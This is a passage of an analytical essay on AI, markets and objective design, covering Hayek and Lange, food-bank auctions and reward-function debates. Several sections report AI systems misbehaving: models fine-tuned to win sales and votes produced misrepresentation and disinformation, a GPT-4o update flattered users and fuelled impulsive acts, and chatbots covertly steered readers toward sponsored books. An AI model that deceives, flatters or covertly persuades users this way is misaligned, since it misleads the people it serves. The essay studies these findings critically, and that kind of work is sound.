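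Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have the information it needed, because that information is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". A market doesn't need to collect it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less, although hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

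Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He thought a computer could now solve the planners' equations in under a second, and he described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. A faster computer answers the objection that the equations are too hard to solve, but it doesn't answer Hayek's objection, which was about where the numbers in them would come from.

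AI might. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a chain of cafés whose managers know their own neighbourhoods. If that knowledge can't leave a manager's head, the chain produces more when she owns her café. Headquarters can't run it without her anyway, and owning it gives her more reason to put effort into learning what customers like. AI changes this in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, for example by learning from sales records, and it lets headquarters keep track of more cafés at once. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more if

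λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. Coordination by headquarters makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable. Without headquarters, she could achieve a share α of that effort's uncoordinated value. Suppose there are 21 cafés and α is one half. If headquarters can keep track of only three, coordination has to make effort 10.85 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to do better. If AI lets it keep track of all 21, the figure drops to 1.55.

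Some companies already use computers to centralise decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters decides what each store will stock. These examples don't show that a planner could do without markets, because Walmart still buys and sells at prices it doesn't fully control.

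Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to collect, such as how to handle rare cases or what someone with unusual tastes would like, but they expect the amount to shrink. Two other problems don't depend on how much AI can learn. People have a reason to exaggerate their needs to a planner who hands things out for free, whereas a buyer has to give something up. And like the planning office with too few bricks, a planner who knew exactly what everyone wanted would still have to choose whose wants to meet first.

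### Can people still read the prices?

AI could also weaken the prices that Hayek relied on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) describes "asymmetric understanding". AI traders can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to understand or predict AI traders, whose decision rules don't translate into human concepts.

Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, explains why investors can learn less from prices when they don't understand how AI systems trade. If a mining company's shares jump, investors assume that someone who wants to make money has learned something good about the mine. That inference depends on knowing how traders behave. If an AI system bought the shares for reasons nobody can follow, investors could infer little from the jump.

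Hayek might answer that prices never depended on such understanding, since a manufacturer can save tin without knowing why it costs more. That holds if the price rose because tin became scarcer, but if AI traders pushed it up by reacting to one another, manufacturers would be saving tin for no reason. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how AI speculators could distort prices by coordinating to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise. Markets could also go wrong quickly. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in the American stock market.

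Brunnermeier presents all this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and he thinks AI's advantages in finance probably outweigh its risks. He suggests keeping some markets separate so that people have something to fall back on. He doesn't measure whether prices have already become less informative.

### Equal budgets for agents

None of these improvements would help someone who has no money to spend. Tomašev and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered the result of such an auction fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

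If Frank and Ted had bid with equal budgets of tokens instead of dollars, Frank would probably have won the parking space. But equal budgets don't account for differences in need either. Frank may also have to bid for a ramp and a lift that Ted doesn't need, with no more tokens than Ted has. Tomašev and colleagues add that a more capable agent could get more out of the same budget, and that people without agents would be left out.

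### A market that gives more to the needy

In 2005, the American charity Feeding America solved part of this problem without AI. It collects surplus food from manufacturers and shops and passes it to more than 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the charity used to offer each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, ordered by how much food each had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. This gave every area about the same weight of food per client. But the food banks got three quarters of their food from other donors. Feeding America knew little about what they already had, and offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho with a warehouse full of them.

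Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the replacement, an auction in which food banks bid with artificial money called shares. John Arnold, a member of the design group who ran a food bank in Michigan, told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank."

The rules address much of that concern. Each food bank's budget depends on poverty in its area, not on how much money it can raise. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day in proportion to need. If food banks spend 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total need gets 200, however much it spent. Bids are secret, so a large food bank can't assign someone to outbid the others at the last second. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest or split a truckload. A food bank can also earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

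The bids revealed something that the charity couldn't have worked out from its own records. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Prendergast divided foods into cheaper and dearer kinds, and food banks by which kind they favoured. If every food bank had spent its whole budget, the yearly averages between 2005 and 2011 would have been:

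| Pounds of food per food bank | Cheaper foods | Dearer foods |
|---|---|---|
| Under the old queue | 1,910,000 | 573,000 |
| Food banks favouring dearer foods | 1,150,000 | 685,000 |
| Food banks favouring cheaper foods | 2,300,000 | 514,000 |

The first group saved many of its shares, which lowered prices for the second. The second group ended up with 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the more expensive ones than under the queue. Prendergast calls this group "food poor" and concludes that food moved to the neediest areas. That is plausible, but he couldn't see their warehouses, so he inferred who was short of food from what they bought.

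Altmann's *Choice by Design* used bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulated the old queue. The auctions did as much good as the queue would have done with 32.7% more food, enough to support another 35,100 people a day. On average 87.9% of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. About 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Another 48% came from offering many loads at once, which a charity could do without a market. These figures depend on Altmann's model of how food banks bid, but they are consistent with how the food banks have behaved. None has ever asked for a meeting of the committee that hears fairness complaints, and Arnold became one of the system's keenest users.

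The auctions can't increase the supply of food. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank that was trying to get baby formula during a government shutdown. The truckload went to New York for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. A budget based on the number of poor people in an area gives populous areas more to bid with, even if a baby there needs formula no more than a baby in Missouri does.

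### Gains by willingness to pay or by need?

The experiments with AI agents either measured gains in money or did not measure them. Bansal and colleagues valued what each customer wanted at twice its average price, so getting someone an expensive dinner counted for more than getting someone a cheap one. The participants in Anthropic's experiment all worked at an AI company. Both experiments suggest that agents can arrange trades people want, but neither tested whether goods reached the people who needed them most.

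Feeding America's gain is better established, and it is largely a gain when measured by need. The food banks bid what they are willing to pay, but in a currency that the charity hands out according to need. This divides the work in a way that neither Hayek nor Lange proposed. The charity decides how much each area can spend, because it can estimate need from poverty figures. Each food bank decides whether it wants cereal or potatoes, because the charity could never have known that.

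AI agents could make auctions like this cheaper to run and easier for small organisations to enter. But the food banks have shown little interest in delegating. Feeding America offered to bid for them, and none accepted except to cover a director's holiday. The budgets would also be much harder to copy than the bidding. Feeding America was giving away donated food to organisations that shared its purpose, so it could hand out shares without taking anything from anyone. A government that wanted to match spending power to need across a whole economy would have to tax people who would rather keep their money.

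## What happens when AI is trained to sell, win votes or hold attention?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to sell products, win votes and attract likes, then checked whether success made the models less honest. The name comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), about competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value. El and Zou define the bargain as "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment", where alignment means that an AI system behaves as people want it to.

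### How the models learned to compete

The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each have about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the sales task, a model read a product description and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. These characters came from an existing dataset and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other tasks, the models wrote speeches for simulated voters, based on real candidates' biographies, and posts about news articles for simulated social media users.

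El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever pitch most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments, by reducing the loss

L = −log P(m* | a) − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂).

Here, a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the pitches, m* is the winning pitch, tᵢ is customer i's comment, and P is the probability the model assigns to each text. The formula leaves out accuracy, making it an omitted attribute of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers, though a short round of training stops well before the end state they describe. The only protection for accuracy was an instruction in the prompt to stay true to the description.

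El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful text. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm before | Harm after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
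| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

A gain of 5.9 points means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 55.9% of the time.

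The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales increase came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the rise in deception came from training it with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

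Apart from populism, the harms were rare. The 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is still a lower rate than Llama's before training. Llama's rate fell with training. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by about three pitches in 1,024, but even that increase is uncertain, because two of El and Zou's three runs of the check gave 2.54% both before and after training.

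In sales, the model that improved more had the smaller increase in misrepresentation, which is evidence against the idea that success requires dishonesty. Under rejection fine-tuning, Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate hardly changed. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen pitches, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the change.

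### What simulated customers can and can't show

Some of the misleading text was plainly wrong. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, where the article reported at least 78. But the test for disinformation only checked whether the text contained numbers that weren't in the source, so it would flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a lie that didn't include a number.

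The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with bare demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and town or country) in place of the characters. The models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

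Real people preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. The significance test slightly overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 descriptions would have been misleading, so people must mostly have been responding to something else, probably livelier writing.

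The experiment is most convincing as a warning about how easily this can happen. Like the pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high, these models learned bad behaviour that nobody had asked for. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics chip, so almost any seller could afford it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the large models that companies now deploy, which have had far more safety training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also rejected El and Zou's election task, though it accepted the other two.

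The experiment also doesn't show that dishonesty would be profitable in a real market. A simulated customer never receives the watch case, so she can't send it back or warn her friends. Adam Smith's dealer stayed honest because his customers could do those things. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrication. Their claim that competition "erodes alignment" is about the models' behaviour, and they did not measure whether anyone came to care less about honesty.

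### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media companies have optimised for attention on a much larger scale. An engagement-based feed prioritises posts that users are likely to click, share or reply to, whether the replies are angry or grateful.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one that put the newest posts first. The engagement-based feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted, which reduced anger and hostility but may also have shown users more views they already agreed with.

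In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than random selections did, so maximising engagement led away from what they had chosen.

People may ask for the news they think they ought to read, so stated preferences aren't a perfect standard either. Still, both studies fit subordination better than erosion, because users could say what they wanted and the feed optimised something else.

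### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift towards flattery worse. Correctness was still part of the objective but no longer had enough weight. Cross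 and colleagues' restaurant example illustrates this kind of mistake.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

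Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may still want honest advice and not realise she isn't getting it, so her rating is poor evidence that she values honesty less. The quick withdrawal is also evidence against entrenchment in this case, although flattery this obvious is easier to catch than a slight bias.

### Selling through a chatbot

OpenAI now has a more direct commercial goal for ChatGPT. Its advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), although some agencies had just complained about poor results. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model infers what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers can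 have the system aim for clicks likely to lead to a sale or another result they want. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a more visual format and better tools for measuring adverts' results.

Choosing which advert to show is separate from writing the answer, so none of this shows that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if a chatbot's answers did favour advertisers. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from it. Some readers used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

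| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

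Accuracy here means the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually promoted. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero. The labels made no significant difference to what people chose. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. Each could keep the chosen book or swap it for $1, and readers in the persuasion groups were about as likely to keep theirs as other readers. But the sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. A real company would promote whatever earns it the most, which could easily be a worse deal for the buyer.

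Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of readers who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. Some readers evidently still cared about impartial advice and objected to the steering itself, even though they had been happy with the same book a few minutes earlier.

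Users may have a simple defence. In tests on 12 models reported in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short added request from the user removed the models' bias towards sponsored products, except when those products were harmful, where a defence would matter most. Shoppers also have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and fewer than a quarter of the readers in the two persuasion groups without labels noticed any bias.

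### Open and covert persuasion

In politics, the results depend heavily on whether a persuasive conversation happens at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people arguing for British policies in live text chats. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

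The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Surprisingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Training a model only to win votes would therefore reward it for adding more claims but do little to reward checking them. That fits the unsourced numbers in the election speeches from El and Zou's study, although the models in that study were much weaker.

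In another experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity.

Among people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations.

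People were paid to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

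Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to one percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never came across the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. That explains only part of the result. The estimated effect was still just 0.068 among the people it did reach, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.

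People rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. Velez and colleagues point out that they deliberately kept their instructions restrained, and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive rather than only instruct it.

The finding is reassuring about politics but may not apply to shopping. Elections and voting made up only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to figures Velez and colleagues cite. But when a customer asks a shopping chatbot for a book, the chatbot has an immediate opportunity to sell one.

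### Do feeds change how people feel about each other?

A shift in opinion isn't evidence that values have eroded, because someone can change her mind about basic income and still care as much about fairness. Goodwill towards opponents and trust in strangers are closer to the non-economic values that critics of markets feared losing. Some field trials have changed what people see and directly measured the effect on both.

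*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers raised some users' exposure to posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and lowered other users' exposure. Those who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. These shifts in both directions are good evidence that the posts themselves were responsible. Reposts and likes didn't change significantly.

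A larger trial randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms for Facebook, X and Reddit, according to *The Results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge with Jonathan Stray*. One algorithm promoted posts with nuance, compassion and personal stories, and demoted threats and insults. Another added news from a politically balanced set of sources.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that partisan dislike fell by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations for these two. A randomly chosen person from the first group would be less hostile than one from the control group about 51 times in 100. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Empathy across party lines and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

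There is some evidence that what a feed promotes can reduce goodwill, but the effects are small. The trials also can't show how a decade of such feeds affects people, or how they affect children who grow up with them.

The researchers emphasise that average engagement across the three platforms held steady, which would mean that a company could make its feed less hostile without losing engagement. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford looks at the platforms separately and finds that engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose only on X. Nobody knows why, but he speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that people welcomed a break from it. If he is right, a company that cares only about attention has a reason to make its feed less hostile once hostility starts to reduce engagement, but it would stop well before the point its users would choose.

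## Can other values be written into the objective, or must they limit it?

A company that wants its feed to leave people on better terms can give goodwill some weight in the ranking formula, or set a level below which the formula must not push it. Governments have long used both strategies on markets. A tax on smoke charges a factory's owners for the damage and lets them keep maximising profit, while a ban on child labour forbids the practice however profitable it is.

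Suppose a tonne of output earns a factory £50 and its smoke does £30 of damage to the neighbours. With a tax of £30 a tonne, the factory carries on, and the output is worth more than the harm. If the damage were £70, a £70 tax would stop production. The government doesn't need to know how profitable the factory is, only what the smoke costs. (If officials measure that by willingness to pay, smoke over a poor district will look cheaper.)

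AI developers write values into an objective by giving each goal a weight and adding up the results. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of travel time and safety, and treats the weights as one person's preferences. Two passengers who both care about travel time and safety can still need different weights.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains AI search agents with a reward of this kind:

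R = F + 0.25P.

F is the score for the final answer and P is the score for the agent's progress in finding useful information, both from 0 to 1. The small weight on P limits the trade-off between them but does not remove it. The progress bonus can never lift a completely wrong answer above a completely right one, but it can lift an answer that scores 0.5 above one that scores 0.7.

Developers can also estimate weights from what people say they prefer. The method in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) produces a range of weights that all fit those stated preferences, so somebody still has to choose among them.

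### Weights and floors on the recommendation site

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system that maximises revenue and engagement but leaves out diversity and wellbeing, which are equally important. The example shows what can be achieved by writing the missing values into the objective and by limiting the objective.

| Objective | Floors | A and B (each) | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
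| A + B | None | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| A + B | D at least 5 | 6.12 | 0 | 5 | 17.2 |
| A + B | C and D at least 4 | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| A + B + 0.5C + 0.5D | None | 6.32 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| A + B + C + D | None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

The floor on wellbeing does not protect diversity, which still falls to zero. Protecting both values works much better, even when the weights are wrong. Weights of a half, when the correct weights are one, still recover most of the lost utility.

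Floors of 5 on both values would also give the full utility of 20. Floors of 7 would lower it to 16, and the site doesn't have the resources to meet two floors of 8. Whoever sets a floor therefore has to know what the site's resources allow as well as what matters.

Both strategies also need some measure of diversity and wellbeing, which the designers lacked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another limit, under which the system must leave the omitted values exactly as they are, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But if the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and wellbeing take up 98 of the 100 units of resources, and a system that can't change them can't improve anything.

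Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get round this by keeping all but two values fixed at a time. In each round, the system trades the value people most want more of against the one they can best spare. On this site, it could first trade diversity against revenue until both reached 5, then do the same with wellbeing and engagement. Utility would reach 20 in two rounds. This method requires someone who knows which values to trade and a system that can keep the others unchanged. They concede that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

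### Is a floor a price in disguise?

An economist might say that the two strategies are the same. With floors of 4 on diversity and wellbeing, raising either floor slightly would reduce revenue and engagement by 0.69 units for each unit of diversity or wellbeing gained. Economists call this rate a shadow price. If the designers replaced the floors with weights of 0.69 on diversity and wellbeing, the system would produce the same outcome. A regulator who insists on a floor of 4 is therefore acting as if the last unit of diversity were worth 0.69 units of revenue.

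The two strategies give different results when circumstances change. Suppose advertisers start paying twice as much, so the company counts each unit of revenue double. With weights of 0.69, the system cuts diversity and wellbeing from 4 to 2.8. With floors, both stay at 4 and the shadow price rises to 1.08, because a floor acts like a price that rises with the gain from breaching it.

Defenders of rights see this difference as the reason to have a right. A candidate who doubles his offer for votes does not strengthen the case for letting people sell them. Walzer, Anderson and Satz defend limits on markets by appealing to what goods mean, how people value them or whether people stand as equals, and a higher bid doesn't resolve any of those concerns. On their view, the shadow price measures how much of the objective is given up to protect a right, but it is not part of the justification for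 that right.

The cost still matters, since a site that must give up most of its revenue may close. Protecting every value absolutely would also be impractical. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) separates absolute values, such as the rule that parents must never sexually abuse their children, from relative ones, such as a preference for sustainable goods. He thinks the great majority are relative.

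Heylighen doesn't trust weights either. If sustainability matters more than safety, he asks, does it matter three times as much, or one and a half times? He prefers the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. This avoids ranking everything on one scale, but somebody has to set all the limits.

### The dispute over scalar reward

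In *Reward is enough* (2021), the AI researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This reward is a scalar, or single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of goals.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a site has three possible designs. One scores 10 for revenue and 0 for wellbeing, another scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the third design always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. Maximising revenue while requiring wellbeing of at least 4 does select it.

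This is an objection to weighted sums more than to single numbers. Multiplying the two scores also produces a single number, but the compromise then scores 16 and the extremes score 0.

Strict priorities are a harder case. Suppose safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. However large a weight safety gets, some difference in safety will be small enough for a gain in speed to outweigh it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent some priorities of this kind. (If safety comes in a few fixed grades and speed has a maximum, a large enough weight will do.)

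Vamplew and colleagues thought that maximising one number was dangerous. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns a reward for every round pebble it collects, and so learns to use tools, persuade people and perhaps build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues found this strikingly similar to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that uses up the world to make paperclips. They wanted developers to keep the goals separate and work out the best behaviour for many different trade-offs between them. People could then see the trade-offs, but would still have to choose between them, and could revise their choice later.

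In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed that, under their assumptions, a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. One of these, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A floor can break this rule. Suppose plans A and B both give an expected wellbeing of 4, the minimum allowed, and A earns more revenue. Plan C gives no wellbeing. Any gamble between A and C, even with a one-in-a-million chance of C, brings expected wellbeing below 4 and is ruled out. A for certain is better than B, but every gamble is worse than B, so there is no break-even point. The floor on the recommendation site could therefore match a weight in one set of circumstances, but no single reward could replace it in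 all circumstances.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a scalar reward lets a model make up for a breach of privacy or safety by being more helpful. The paper suggests keeping some constraints separate during training, or leaving them to specialised checks outside the model.

Turning priorities back into one number can result in a higher reward for missing them. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on a checklist of nine items, five of them primary. To put the primary items first, it counts only those items towards the reward if an idea meets at least four of them. Otherwise all nine count. Under the published formula, an idea that meets every primary item gets a reward of 5, while one that fails two of them but meets all four secondary items gets 7.

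### Values without a common measure

Completeness, another of the five axioms, requires that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to AI and concludes that "there are no correct weights" for such values, however much developers learn about people.

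A person can think neither of two options is better without being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman is choosing between teaching and nursing and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for nursing would settle the matter, so if she is still torn after that offer, they were not equal.

Training data usually can't record this. People compare two answers from a model and have to choose one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that they aren't allowed to call the answers incomparable. Developers often fit their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is

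P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)),

where u is the score the model gives each answer. If half the choices favour an honest answer and half a kind one, both get the same score. A system that maximises the score will then let the slightest improvement in either answer decide between them, which is what the woman choosing a career refused to do. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that the conflict may be within one person, so asking more people wouldn't resolve it.

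Some conflicts between values can be resolved without weighting one against the other. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers an agent committed to both compassion and honesty, and argues that looking more closely at the options may reveal one that is better on both counts. For example, a doctor choosing between blunt truth and vague reassurance might find that she can tell the patient everything over two visits, with his daughter there. This could be kinder than the blunt truth and more honest than the vague reassurance.

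Incommensurability is a good reason to doubt that more data will reveal the right weights. It is a weaker argument for limits, because minimum standards of honesty and kindness can also conflict, and then someone has to choose between them.

### Limits on the optimisation itself

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that adding terms to the objective can't protect certain values. Functional misalignment is her term for a mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and what people want from it, which can occur even when the system works exactly as its designers intended.

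She describes three mechanisms. Recommendation systems learn mostly from quick, emotional reactions, because these are easier to predict than considered judgements. What people see affects what they click, and their clicks train the system. Across millions of users, these loops can produce results that nobody chose, such as hostility between political groups.

Her clearest example is the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated each group, but they differed widely between groups with identical settings, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. Early luck had put some songs near the top, where more people found them.

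Lerman concludes that stable preferences and a diversity of ideas "require placing limits" on optimisation, because the threat to them comes from the feedback loop. Adding a term to the objective to protect them might fail. A feed rewarded for keeping users' preferences stable, for example, could show each person the same few things until they stopped looking for anything else. Their preferences would be stable, but the feed would have caused the harm the term was meant to prevent.

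Her paper's argument is theoretical and doesn't prove that every such term must fail. She calls trials of friendlier ranking formulas promising, and those formulas did reduce partisan dislike slightly. She leaves the design of the limits open. One possible limit would stop a feed from using last night's clicks to choose this morning's posts. A regulator could check compliance without measuring anyone's wellbeing, which is an advantage over a floor.

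### Who chooses the objective?

Weights and limits both depend on who sets them. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) argues that the conflict is often between the people who choose an algorithm's objective and everyone else. A social network's algorithm that maximises advertising clicks and harms teenagers' mental health may be perfectly aligned with the company.

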